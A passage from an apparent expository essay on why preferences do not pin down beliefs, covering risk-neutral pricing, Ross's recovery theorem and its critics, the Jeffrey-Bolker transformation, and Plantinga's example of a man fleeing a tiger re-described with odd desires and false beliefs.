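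The match for small bets also depends on her present wealth. With equal probabilities and logarithmic utility, q(boom) is her wealth in a bust divided by the sum of her wealth in a boom and her wealth in a bust. If she inherits $100, she will have $300 in a boom or $150 in a bust, and q(boom) rises from 0.2 to 1/3. An observer who took q for her beliefs would conclude that the inheritance had made her more hopeful about the economy. If she instead insured herself at even odds until she had $125 in both states, q(boom) would be 0.5, the probability she actually gave a boom all along.

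### Why smaller stakes don't reveal her beliefs

De Finetti defined people's probabilities by the rates at which they would bet money. Baccelli notes that this method identifies beliefs only for risk-neutral agents. Keeping the stakes small doesn't remove this restriction, even though marginal utility then hardly changes during the bet. As the investor's stakes shrink towards zero, her betting odds for a boom approach 1:4, although she thinks a boom and a bust equally likely.

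Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler explained in a 1988 paper that an expert's other interests in an event distort a small bet in the same way that they can distort a scored forecast. The odds she bets at are her true odds multiplied by the ratio of her marginal utilities in the two states, and reducing the stakes doesn't change that ratio. The ratio equals 1 if the rest of her fortune doesn't depend on the event, so the bets of an investor with a secure salary and no shares would reveal her opinion of the economy. To use this condition, an interviewer has to know what the expert owns as well as how she bets.

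In *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, Nau (1995) leaves a person's probabilities and utilities mixed together and divides the small gambles she accepts into two kinds. "Belief gambles" reveal her probabilities distorted by her marginal utility for money, and "preference gambles" reveal her utilities with the opposite distortion. The two distortions cancel, so an adviser can still work out which decision is best for her.

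Suppose the investor can have one of two free memberships. A golf club would add 0.03 to her utility in a boom and nothing in a bust, while a community garden would add 0.02 in a bust and nothing in a boom. She thinks a boom and a bust are equally likely, so her expected utility gain is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 from the club and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 from the garden. An adviser who can measure only money finds that she would pay about $6 for the club in a boom and about $1 for the garden in a bust. The adviser weights these amounts by her betting rates, which makes the club worth 0.2 × 6 = $1.20 and the garden 0.8 × 1 = $0.80. The club is worth 1.5 times as much as the garden on both calculations, and the adviser doesn't need to know what probability she gives to a boom.

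*Bayesianism without priors, acts without consequences* (Nau 2005) accordingly treats betting rates for money as the observable parameters of belief. These rates work well for someone advising the investor or predicting what she will do. They are less useful to a friend who values her opinion and is deciding whether to open a restaurant. Baccelli points out that people often consult an expert to improve their own decisions. The friend needs her 0.5, because the 0.2 partly reflects how poor she would be in a bust, which has nothing to do with the restaurant.

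### The same mixture in market prices

A *state price* is the price today of a claim that pays $1 in one state and nothing in any other. Suppose interest is zero, and the market charges $0.20 for the boom claim and $0.80 for the bust claim. At these prices, the investor has no reason to trade. Neither does someone with the same utility function who will have $100 in either state and believes the boom has a probability of 0.2. We can't tell from the prices alone which of them is in the market. Nau and McCardle (1991) likewise interpret risk-neutral probabilities as products of probabilities and marginal utilities, and hold that personal probabilities and utilities are inseparable and partly indeterminate.

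Traders who price options can ignore the difference. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90, again with no interest. The risk-neutral probability of a rise is 1/3, because that makes the expected price $100. An option to buy the share for $100 will be worth $20 or nothing, so its price is a third of $20, or $6.67. A trader could get the same payoffs by buying two-thirds of a share for $66.67, using $60 of borrowed money and $6.67 of their own. A trader who thinks a rise almost certain and one who thinks it unlikely must therefore agree on the option's price, or someone could make a riskless profit. As *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) explains, risk-neutral probabilities are prices scaled to add up to 1, and they need not match anyone's beliefs or how often prices have risen.

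Anyone who wants to infer a forecast from market prices needs to separate investors' beliefs from their marginal utility. Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, imply a higher risk-neutral probability of a 25 per cent fall in a month than past returns would suggest. Investors may expect crashes more often than history warrants, or they may be willing to pay a great deal for protection. Ross (2015) argued in *The Recovery Theorem* that, under certain conditions, one can work out from the prices themselves how much each contributes.

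### Recovering beliefs from prices

Ross considers an economy that moves between finitely many states, where the probability of each move depends only on the current state. A state price is the probability of the move multiplied by the *pricing kernel*, which reflects impatience and marginal utility. His crucial assumption is *transition independence*. For a move from state i to state j, the kernel must have the form

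δ · h(j)/h(i)

where δ is a discount factor and h is a positive number for each state, such as the marginal utility of money there. He also assumes that nobody can make a riskless profit and that the economy can get from any state to any other, though not necessarily in one step.

For example, an economy could be in one of two states. The observer knows each claim's current price and what it would be if the economy were in the other state.

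| | Price of $1 in a boom next year | Price of $1 in a bust next year |
|---|---|---|
| Boom now | 0.864 | 0.12 |
| Bust now | 0.192 | 0.72 |

Let a dollar be worth k times as much in a bust as in a boom. Dividing each price by its kernel gives a probability. From a boom, these are 0.864/δ and 0.12/(δk), and from a bust they are 0.192k/δ and 0.72/δ. Since the probabilities in each row must add up to 1,

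0.864 + 0.12/k = δ

0.192k + 0.72 = δ

These equations have two solutions, k = 1.25 and k = −0.5. Marginal utility can't be negative, so k is 1.25 and δ is 0.96. Investors therefore believe that the probability of a boom is 0.9 after a boom and 0.25 after a bust. (The risk-neutral probabilities are 0.878 and 0.211.) For any number of states, the Perron–Frobenius theorem about matrices guarantees that exactly one solution has only positive values. Ross needs neither a record of past returns nor a formula for utility.

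Ross tried the method on S&P 500 options from 27 April 2011. It gave an expected return of about 6 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent in the historical data. It put the chance of a fall of more than 32 per cent within six months at 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.08 per cent in simulations drawn from returns since 1960. If that is right, investors thought a crash far more likely than the record suggested, and their caution was partly real pessimism. But Ross had to estimate most of the table of prices, because no market trades claims for states the economy isn't in. His quarterly estimate of δ was 1.0018, which would mean that investors preferred later money to earlier money, while monthly data gave 0.9977. He called the exercise "indicative rather than conclusive".

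### What the method may recover instead

Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2016) reply in *Misspecified Recovery* that the method can return a probability distribution that nobody believes. In the example, without transition independence, four prices have to determine two independent probabilities and four values of the kernel. Only the assumption of transition independence therefore prevents an observer from changing the probabilities in each row and adjusting the kernel, which here takes the place of utility, so that every price stays the same.

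The assumption fails if shocks have permanent effects. Suppose the investor stands for the whole market and starts with $100. A boom doubles her wealth and a bust halves it, each with a probability of 0.5, and the same thing happens every year from the new level. She spends in proportion to her wealth and has a discount factor of 0.76. The state prices are then 0.76 × 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.19 for a boom and 0.76 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.76 for a bust, whatever happened last year. Ross's two equations become

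0.19 + 0.76/k = δ

0.19k + 0.76 = δ

The positive solution is k = 1 and δ = 0.95. This implies that a dollar is worth the same in a boom as in a bust, and that the market's probability of a boom is 0.19/0.95 = 0.2. The method therefore wrongly describes the cautious investor as the pessimist who cares only about money. Ross proves that his method always returns the risk-neutral probabilities when the interest rate is the same in every state, as it is here.

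The error arises because a boom this year makes the investor richer in every later year, and the labels "boom" and "bust" don't record how rich she has become. Transition independence implies that marginal utility returns to its starting value whenever the economy returns to the same state. Borovička and colleagues show that the recovered probabilities include investors' adjustments for long-term risk. The ratio of recovered to true probabilities is 0.4 for a boom and 1.6 for a bust. This ratio averages 1 under the true probabilities, so the running product of the yearly ratios is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. Ross's method recovers investors' beliefs only if this product always equals 1, but here it changes every year.

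Ross could answer that the state should include the investor's wealth. But there would then be infinitely many possible states, and his proof relies on a finite number. He acknowledges that in his example of steady random growth, the equation has many positive solutions and prices don't reveal the average return. He suggests cutting off extreme outcomes or assuming that marginal utility has an upper limit. Borovička and colleagues consider a related repair, which replaces permanent shocks with very long-lasting ones, and find that the identification of beliefs remains tenuous.

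The two papers also disagree about *recursive* preferences, under which investors care now about news of the distant future as well as their yearly consumption. Ross says in a footnote that a standard form of these preferences satisfies transition independence. Borovička and colleagues say they are among the cases where the recovered probabilities differ from investors' beliefs, and that the martingale is large enough to matter in many economic models of asset prices. The burden of proof therefore seems to lie with anyone who reads recovered probabilities as beliefs, since permanent growth is an ordinary feature of economies.

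### Testing the recovered beliefs

Jackwerth and Menner (2020) test the theorem on data in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?* Comparing recovered probabilities with later returns would test two assumptions at once, because the theorem doesn't require investors to be right. If the recovered probability of a crash were much higher than the observed frequency, transition independence might be false, or investors might have been too pessimistic. Crashes are also so rare that even a long record gives little evidence of their true frequency.

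Researchers still use the theorem under its conditions. *Interest rate derivatives in a CTMC setting* (2024) applies an extension of it to get real-world probabilities from the prices of interest-rate products. Investors need these probabilities to choose a strategy, but not for pricing. *Equivalent Behavioural Martingale Measure* (2026) lists the theorem as one route to identification under Ross's restrictions. *The Physical Crash Frontier* (2026) says such methods replace assumptions about preferences with assumptions about structure, and reports that Martin and Shi convert risk-neutral crash probabilities into real-world ones for any given degree of risk aversion.

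The beliefs an observer infers from the investor's bets depend on the risk aversion the observer assumes. An observer who knows her wealth and assumes logarithmic utility divides 0.2 and 0.8 by the marginal utilities in the two outcomes, 0.005 and 0.02. Both results are 40, so the observer correctly infers that she thinks the outcomes are equally likely. An observer who assumes she is risk-neutral infers from the same bets that she gives the first outcome a probability of 0.2.

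Some users of market prices prefer to use the mixture as it is. Borovička and colleagues quote a 2012 speech by Narayana Kocherlakota, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who argued that policymakers would do better to base their outlooks on risk-neutral probabilities. These give extra weight to states in which money matters more, much as the investor's 0.8 for a bust does. But a policy large enough to make people much richer in a bust would change the probabilities used to justify it, just as the $40 bet would have changed the investor's.

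## A traveller whose choice of path becomes evidence

Larger bets distinguished the cautious investor from the pessimist because the pessimist had to use the same probability of a boom for every bet. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory without that requirement. An agent in his theory may think a boom more likely if it takes one bet than if it takes another, and an observer can change the agent's probabilities and values together without changing how it ranks the bets, whatever the stakes.

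### Jeffrey's theory

Savage kept acts, states and outcomes apart. Jeffrey treats them all as propositions, such as "I take the left path", "bandits hold the road" and "I reach the city". Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which measures how welcome the news would be that A is true. The agent's own acts have probabilities too. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

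The desirability of an act is therefore the average desirability of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is given the act.

One of Savage's examples of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Jeffrey's theory has no basic outcomes whose value is independent of belief. The mathematician Ethan Bolker built this into his axioms by assuming that every proposition divides into more specific ones, as the swim divides into a swim with cramp and a swim without.

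Bolker (1967) stated the representation theorem for this theory in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. Besides completeness, transitivity and a continuity condition, the theorem needs two axioms. *Averaging* requires that if an agent prefers A to B, and the two are incompatible, then the agent ranks "A or B" between them. *Impartiality* requires that a test of whether two equally desirable propositions, A and B, are equally likely gives the same answer whichever third proposition, C, the agent uses. C must be better or worse than A and B. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then A and B have the same probability, because combining each with C changes its desirability by the same amount.

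### The transformation

Suppose P and V represent an agent's ranking of propositions. Choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and let

P′ = P · (cV + d)

V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

This is the *Jeffrey-Bolker transformation*. It requires ad − bc to be positive, cV + d to be positive for every proposition, and cV + d to equal 1 for T, the proposition that is certain to be true.

To see that the order survives, take two propositions with desirabilities v and w and subtract their new desirabilities:

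(av + b)/(cv + d) − (aw + b)/(cw + d) = (ad − bc)(v − w) / [(cv + d)(cw + d)]

Everything on the right apart from v − w is positive, so the difference has the same sign as before.

The new pair must also obey Jeffrey's averaging rule. Both P and the product Q = P · V are additive, meaning that if A and B are incompatible, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), and likewise for Q. The transformation gives P′ = dP + cQ and P′ · V′ = bP + aQ, which are additive because P and Q are. P′ is also never negative and P′(T) = 1, so P′ is a probability function and V′ obeys the averaging rule. Bolker also proved that no other changes preserve the ranking.

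When c is zero, d must be 1, so the probabilities stay the same and V changes only by a positive affine transformation. Changing the probabilities, or transforming V in any other way, requires a nonzero c.

### The fork in the road

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the transformation with a traveller at a fork. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller thinks all four combinations of world and path equally likely. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the transformation multiplies each probability by 1 + 0.5V and divides each desirability V by the same number.

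| World and path | Destination | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Left World, right path | bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right World, right path | village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Right World, left path | swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |

On the original figures, the left path has a desirability of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and the right path −0.25. On the new figures, the left path has

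(0.375 × 0.667 − 0.1875 × 0.667) / (0.375 + 0.1875) = 0.222

and the right path has −0.286. Both travellers go left.

The original traveller thinks his choice of path is unrelated to which world he is in. The new one gives Left World a probability of 0.375/0.5625 = 2/3 if he goes left, and only 2/7 if he goes right. His false belief is that his choice is correlated with the world, so that whichever path he takes is probably the good one. He still knows where each path leads in each world, and he still gives Left World its correct overall probability of 0.375 + 0.125 = 1/2.

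The traveller might believe that he has an unconscious sense of direction, so that his inclination to go left is a sign of what lies there. He needn't believe that walking left turns the place into Left World. With c = −0.5, he would have the opposite delusion, that he tends to pick the wrong path. Going left would then lower the probability of Left World to 2/7, but he would still prefer to go left.

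The transformation can't give him a false belief about which world he is in. The city and the bandits cancel out in Left World, so its desirability is zero, the same as T's. Since cV + d equals 1 for T, it equals 1 for every proposition as desirable as T, and the transformation leaves the probabilities of those propositions unchanged. If two propositions share some other desirability, their probabilities may change, but the ratio between them stays the same.

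The two travellers still make the same choice after learning new evidence. Suppose a shepherd makes a remark that is three times as probable in Right World as in Left World. The original traveller now rates the left path at −0.125 and the right path at 0.125, while the new one rates them at −0.133 and 0.118, so both switch to the right. They would agree after learning any evidence E, because they would then be choosing between "left and E" and "right and E", propositions that V and V′ already ranked in the same order.

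### Which objectives fit

The desirabilities in the fork are no longer evenly spaced. The new traveller minds the bandits far more than he values the city, which makes him more risk-averse than the original. His optimism about his luck exactly offsets this. This exchange between desirabilities and beliefs resembles the investor's risk-neutral probabilities, but it needs no approximation.

An observer who wants to choose the new objective first has more room than reweighting allowed, though not much. The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation can change the proportions between three desirabilities, but among any four, v₁ to v₄, it preserves the quantity

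(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄) / [(v₁ − v₄)(v₂ − v₃)]

For the city, village, swamp and bandits, this is 1.125 both before and after. If there is a best proposition and a worst one, the observer may assign any new values to those two and to one proposition in between, as long as the three keep their order. These values then determine everything else. The observer can never reverse the preferences, because that would require ad − bc to be negative.

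Sometimes this is enough to re-describe a cautious person as someone who cares only about money. Suppose her desirability for having M thousand dollars is M/(1 + M), so that 0, 1 and 3 thousand are worth 0, 0.5 and 0.75 to her. She prefers $1,000 for certain, worth 0.5, to an even chance of $3,000 or nothing, worth 0.375. An observer can set V′ = V/(1 − V), which equals M, as long as the new probabilities are proportional to P/(1 + M). In the gamble, winning $3,000 then has a weight of 1/4 and winning nothing has a weight of 1, so the probability of winning $3,000 is 0.2. The gamble's expected value is $600, and the money-maximiser also prefers the certain $1,000. For this description to work, she must believe that a prize becomes less likely the larger it is, in exactly this proportion. The method doesn't work for logarithmic utility, because no transformation of this form turns a logarithm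 into a straight line.

### Events as arrows

Vladimir Nesov observed in 2009 that different combinations of probability and utility can express the same preferences. Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, represented this as a diagram, which Demski wrote up. The diagram shows each event as an arrow from the origin that extends P, the event's probability, to the right and Q = P · V upwards. The arrow's slope is V, the event's desirability, so better events have steeper arrows.

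We combine incompatible events by adding their vectors. The city's vector is (0.25, 0.25) and the swamp's is (0.25, −0.125), so the left path's is (0.5, 0.125), which has a slope of 0.25.

The transformation moves the tips of all the arrows by one linear map, and the condition on ad − bc ensures that the map doesn't flip the picture over. The better of two events therefore still points higher. In the worked example, each tip slides sideways by half its height, which takes the left path to (0.5625, 0.125). Demski rotates the picture by 30 degrees instead. The city's arrow swings up towards the vertical, so the city becomes less probable and more desirable, and going left becomes evidence for Right World. (The probabilities then no longer add up to 1, but dividing all of them by the same number repairs that.)

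An observer can turn the arrows only so far. The city's arrow starts at 45 degrees, so turning it by 45 degrees would leave it upright, with a probability of zero. Turning it further would make its probability negative. So a line through the origin can serve as the new vertical axis only if every arrow lies on the same side of it.

### When the freedom disappears

If the traveller's desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be zero. If c were 0.001, cV + d would be negative for any proposition with a low enough desirability, and if c were −0.001, it would be negative for any proposition with a high enough desirability. In the picture, some arrows come arbitrarily close to pointing straight up and others to pointing straight down, so the original vertical axis is the only possible one. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, slides for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, calls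 this case "classic" uniqueness and the other "weird".

The freedom returns if desirability is limited on just one side. If the road could lead to better and better cities without end, but to nothing worse than the bandits, c could still be 0.5. The new desirabilities would approach 2 without reaching it. Broome takes this to mean that having no upper limit doesn't make anything extremely desirable, since the same preferences can also be described with an upper limit.

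Other theories exclude unlimited utilities because of the St Petersburg paradox. If prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, those theories allow a gamble that yields them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. In Jeffrey's theory, the gamble need not exist, because each proposition keeps the probability the agent actually gives it and nobody can assign chosen probabilities to the prizes.

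It is hard to tell which case an agent belongs to. Preferences without limits have no best or worst proposition, but neither do some preferences with limits. Jeffrey found a condition on the ranking that separates the two, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque". The difference matters for Broome's own subject, a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if society's preferences obey expected utility theory and follow everyone's unanimous preferences, they maximise a sum of individual utilities. Proofs usually start by showing that everyone must agree about probabilities. In Jeffrey's theory, Broome could prove such agreement only by adding strong assumptions, including that nobody's desirabilities have limits.

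### Is the denominator a belief?

A sceptic may find the result less interesting than it looks. We start with a ranking, choose numbers that fit it, write each number as a fraction and call the denominator "probability". Since there are other ways to write each number as a fraction, the sceptic may doubt that any of these denominators represents the agent's beliefs.

Part of the answer is that most rankings don't allow such a split, and those that do put limits on the denominator. Suppose the traveller would rather hear that he will get a hot dinner than a cold one, and either of these than that he will get none. But he prefers "cold or none" to "hot or none". This makes sense if he thinks a hot dinner is so unlikely that "hot or none" means he will probably get none. For instance, let hot, cold and none have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and desirabilities of 2, 1 and −1. Then "hot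 or none" is worth −0.4 and "cold or none" 0.11. If a hot dinner were at least as likely as a cold one, "hot or none" would have to be better. So every description that fits his ranking makes the hot dinner less likely than the cold one, and the denominator has to reflect something about likelihood.

Even so, the numerator, Q, behaves as much like a probability as the denominator does. Nesov shifted and scaled the utilities so that all of them were positive and Q added up to 1. Desirability is then the ratio of two probability functions, and Bayes's rule updates both. In the fork, adding 2 to each desirability and halving the result gives 1.5, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.75. Multiplying these by the original traveller's probabilities, each 0.25, gives 0.375, 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.1875, which are exactly the new traveller's probabilities. His beliefs are therefore the product of the original traveller's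 beliefs and values. The ranking doesn't determine which of the two functions is the belief, so some people treat probability itself as a measure of caring.

### Why Savage's theory rules it out

No such transformation is available in Savage's theory. Suppose the traveller can bet on heads or tails in a coin toss, and goes to the city if he wins and to the bandits if he loses. The original traveller thinks the coin is fair, so he values both bets at 0. The new traveller also values them at 0, but only because he thinks the probability of heads is 0.75 if he bets on heads and 0.25 if he bets on tails. Savage's theory requires the probability of heads to be the same for both bets. If it is 0.5, the new traveller values each bet at (0.667 − 2)/2 = −0.667, the same as the swamp, whereas the original traveller prefers both bets to the swamp.

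Samet and Schmeidler (2018), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, connect the two theories. In Savage's model, a single pair of probability and utility represents a family of rankings of events by desirability. Fixing one act gives one such ranking, and Samet and Schmeidler (2019) study this case. With one ranking, an observer may shift probability towards the events that the act makes pleasant. A second act that makes the opposite events pleasant would need the opposite shift, so no single change of probabilities fits both.

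As the swimsuit example showed, Savage gets this extra information partly by asking about acts that nobody could perform. His theory fails two requirements defended in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025): a theory shouldn't make an agent rank things the agent is certain can't happen, and it should let the agent have beliefs about its own acts.

The objection is weaker for the coin, because anyone can bet on a coin. If an observer were entitled to assume that the traveller thinks the coin is fair whichever way he bets, the observer could rule out every value of c except zero. But that is an assumption about the traveller's beliefs, and his preferences between the bets don't establish it.

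The re-description also depends on Jeffrey's way of valuing acts. Suppose the traveller can camp at the fork, which is worth 0 in either world. Going left is better, at 0.25 on the old figures and 0.222 on the new. But if the new traveller reasons as Savage would, giving each world a probability of one half whatever he does, the left path is worth (0.667 − 0.667)/2 = 0, and he is indifferent between going left and camping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the two formulas agree when acts are independent of states and each act and state together settle the outcome. The original traveller meets both conditions, but after the transformation his acts are no longer independent of the states.

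Many philosophers think an agent deciding how to act should reason as Savage does. Broome's example is a game against a twin who thinks as you do. You each get 5 if both of you are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If you think there is a 0.9 chance that your twin will act as you do, Jeffrey's formula gives 4.5 for being nice and 1.6 for being nasty. Yet being nasty earns you more whatever your twin does, and your choice has no effect on hers. Broome concedes that Jeffrey's theory, taken as a guide to action, seems to confuse evidence with causes. He defends it as a theory of value, because learning that you were going to be nice would be good news.

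The same reply would cover the re-described traveller, but with a drawback. He ranks every proposition as the original traveller does, but whether he would take the same path depends on whether he treats his choice as evidence when deciding.

### Asking which is more likely

Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, removes the freedom by starting with two rankings of propositions instead of one, the first by preference and the second by likelihood. A coherence axiom stops the two from conflicting where preferences already imply something about likelihood, as they do with the traveller's dinner. Joyce proves that the probability function is then unique, and that desirability is unique apart from its zero and unit. The probability function is unique because of a theorem by Villegas (1964), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: when propositions can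 be divided without end, as Bolker assumes, two probability functions that put all of them in the same order are identical.

One answer from the traveller would be enough to determine c. We could ask him how likely he is to reach the city compared with meeting the bandits. With d = 1, the transformed probabilities of these outcomes are 0.25 × (1 + c) and 0.25 × (1 − c). If he says they are equally likely, c must be zero. If he says the city is three times as likely, c is 0.5 and he is the optimist. Any two propositions would work, as long as one is more desirable than the other.

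Herrmann and colleagues accept this remedy, along with unlimited desirabilities, as a way to make the probabilities unique. In the discussion of their post, they describe the freedom left without such additions as imprecision built into the theory.

Someone who hoped to derive beliefs from preferences will object that Joyce has assumed what had to be derived. Joyce thinks that hope is mistaken, because reducing the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire makes belief too much a matter of what is useful and forces theorists to demand implausibly rich preferences. The objection also loses some force because Jeffrey's ranking doesn't come from choices alone. The traveller can choose a path, but nobody will offer him a choice between Left World and Right World. To learn that he ranks them equally, an observer has to ask him which he would rather hear was true, and could just as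 easily ask which he thinks is more likely.

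## A man who runs from a tiger he wants to meet

The re-described traveller was wrong about what his choice of path indicated, but he still knew where each path led in each world. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagines a man who is wrong about what his own acts do. Paul, a prehistoric man, runs away whenever he sees a tiger. The obvious explanation is that he wants to live and thinks tigers are dangerous, but Plantinga offers several others. Paul may think the tiger is a big friendly cat and want to pet it, but believe that the best way to pet it is to run away from it. He may want a tiger to eat him, but doubt that this one will and run off to find one that is more likely to. Or he may want to win a 1,600-metre race and think the tiger is the starting signal.

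Plantinga used Paul to argue against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Natural selection acts on behaviour, and false beliefs can produce the right behaviour if they come with the right desires. He concluded that a naturalist who accepts evolution has a reason to distrust all her beliefs, including naturalism. The example of Paul supports only part of that argument. For creatures whose beliefs do guide their behaviour and help them survive, Plantinga was willing to put the probability of mostly reliable faculties at about 0.9. He relied more heavily on doubts about whether the content of a belief can affect behaviour at all in a purely material brain. Only the pairing of odd desires with false beliefs is relevant to re-describing an agent.

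Plantinga admits that it is easier to find such a pairing for one act than for a whole life. He answers that Paul might believe that every plant and animal is a witch. "This witch is good to eat" and "that witch will eat me" would then be false, but Paul would eat and flee as he does now. However, this Paul has new beliefs and his old desires, so he isn't pursuing a different objective. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (2000), Plantinga makes the stronger claim that many systems of belief and desire would produce all of a person's behaviour, even though most of the beliefs in each are false. He doesn't say which desires such a system could contain. If the observer may choose any beliefs about what acts bring about, almost any desires will fit the behaviour.

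### A recipe for any objective

Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U that never goes below m or above M. Let V be any other utility function that isn't constant, so that there is some outcome b that V ranks above some other outcome w. The observer leaves the agent's beliefs about the states alone and relabels the outcomes. Wherever the original agent expects outcome x, the re-described agent expects a lottery that yields b with chance

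t(x) = (U(x) − m) / (M − m)

and w otherwise. Since U(x) lies between m and M, t(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lottery's expected V is

V(w) + t(x) · [V(b) − V(w)] = α · U(x) + β

where α = [V(b) − V(w)] / (M − m), which is positive, and β = V(w) − α · m. Neither depends on x. If act f leads to each outcome x with probability p_f(x), then the re-described agent values f at

Σ p_f(x) · [α · U(x) + β] = α · EU(f) + β

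This is a positive affine transformation of the original expected utility, so the two agents rank all acts in the same order. The proof also allows act-state dependence, because p_f can differ from act to act.

Reweighting cannot do this, because it keeps the agent's ranking of outcomes within each state. The theorem about the bettor assumed that each ticket pays the same under both descriptions.

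Suppose that escaping unharmed has a utility of 10 for Paul, surviving a mauling 1, and being eaten 0. The recipe then completes Plantinga's story about the friendly cat. If Paul cares only about petting tigers, he has to believe that what we call an escape is certain to include petting one, that what we call a mauling has a 10 per cent chance of including it, and that what we call a death has no chance of including it.

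### Wanting the opposite

The hardest objective to attribute to Paul is V = −U, which reverses U's ranking of outcomes. This Paul wants the tiger to eat him and considers escape the worst outcome. Under the recipe, he mistakes death for escape, escape for death, and a mauling for a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of escape and a 10 per cent chance of death.

Suppose he has three options when the tiger appears. If he stands still, it will certainly eat him. If he climbs a tree, the tiger will maul him but he will live. If he runs, he has a 20 per cent chance of getting away unharmed, and otherwise it will eat him.

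| | What would happen | Value to ordinary Paul | What reversed Paul expects | Value to reversed Paul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | death | 0 | escape | −10 |
| Climb the tree | mauling | 1 | 90% escape, 10% death | −9 |
| Run | 20% escape, 80% death | 2 | 20% death, 80% escape | −8 |

Each value in the last column is 10 lower than the ordinary one, so both men run, and both would choose the tree over standing still.

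Swapping the best and worst outcomes would not have been enough. If reversed Paul knew what a mauling was, he would value it at −1 and climb the tree. Ordinary Paul places a mauling a tenth of the way up from death to escape, so reversed Paul has to mistake it for something a tenth of the way up his own scale, at −9. Because no single outcome has that value for him, he has to mistake the mauling for the lottery.

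The observer has some choice about which false beliefs to attribute to Paul. Paul can be right about maulings if he believes that escape is death and that death is a lottery with an 8/9 chance of death and a 1/9 chance of escape. He then values standing still at −1.11, the tree at −1 and running at −0.89, so he ranks them in the same order as before.

### Utilities without limits

The recipe relies on U having limits, because t(x) is a probability, and it can fail without them. Suppose an agent values money in proportion to the amount, with no upper limit, and an observer wants to attribute to it an objective V that lies between 0 and 1. Let W(x) be the expected V of what the agent thinks it is getting when it gets x dollars. Then W(x) also lies between 0 and 1.

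If W is 0 for nothing and 0.01 for $1, it must be 2 for $200, because the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed $1 and a 1/200 chance of $200. But no lottery has an expected V of 2. A smaller W for $1 only raises the prize at which this happens. In general, a description that matches the agent's choices between gambles must make W a positive affine function of U. If U has no upper limit, W can't have one either, but W is an average of values between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1. An observer who only saw the agent choose between guaranteed sums would miss the problem, since any W that rises with money would fit those choices.

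When V has no upper limit either, the observer can pick a lottery with the required expected V for every outcome, however good. The same goes for lower limits. So someone whose happiness has a lower limit but no upper one cannot be re-described as trying to minimise it, because −U has a highest value but no lowest one. Someone whose happiness has no limit in either direction can be, if she mistakes every gain for an equal loss.

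### How much has to be wrong

A reader of *Utility vs Probability* asked Armstrong whether someone who believed that there is only one thing agents ought to maximise could describe every agent as maximising that "correct thing" with false beliefs. The reader feared "value imperialism", in which people correct one another's supposed mistakes of fact instead of recognising that they have different values. Armstrong replied that such redescriptions wouldn't be easy. For a complex utility function, he thought it was hard to turn a maximiser into a minimiser "without redefining the entire universe".

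The recipe shows that such a re-description is always possible if the utility function is bounded, but Armstrong was right that it requires false beliefs. If reversed Paul correctly recognised two outcomes that ordinary Paul values differently, the two men would choose differently between them, and the re-description would fail. So reversed Paul can be right only about outcomes that share a single level of utility, and he must misidentify all the others.

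How much the re-described agent must be wrong about depends on how many things the agent cares about. A chess player who cares only about results might assign 1 to a win, 1/2 to a draw and 0 to a loss. We can re-describe him as wanting to lose if we suppose he thinks checkmate loses the game for whoever delivers it. He is still right about draws, how the pieces move and everything away from the board. A person who cares about her health, her friends, music and the weather would have to be wrong about nearly everything she notices. Armstrong's reply therefore depends on the word "complex".

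Other objectives require much less false belief than the reverse of the agent's own objective. Suppose Paul cares only about whether the ghosts of his ancestors are content. He knows exactly what tigers do to people. He also believes that the ghosts are certain to be content if he escapes, have a 10 per cent chance of being content if a tiger mauls him, and have no chance if it eats him. He then behaves like ordinary Paul. All his beliefs about tigers are true, and his only error is about what makes the ghosts content, which nobody can check.

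Anyone with bounded utilities can be described as pursuing the "correct" objective under some set of beliefs, so finding beliefs that fit is no evidence that a person has that objective.

### What Paul must think of his senses

So far Paul has been wrong about what will happen when he acts. If his eyes work, he will find out. Suppose he wants to die and considers two theories. On the first, a tiger eats nine in ten of the people who run and one in ten of those who stand still. The second reverses these odds. He begins 99 per cent sure of the first theory, so he runs. But each escape is nine times as probable on the second theory as on the first. After two escapes he is 55 per cent sure of the first theory and runs again. After three he is only 12 per cent sure of it, and the next time he sees a tiger he stands still.

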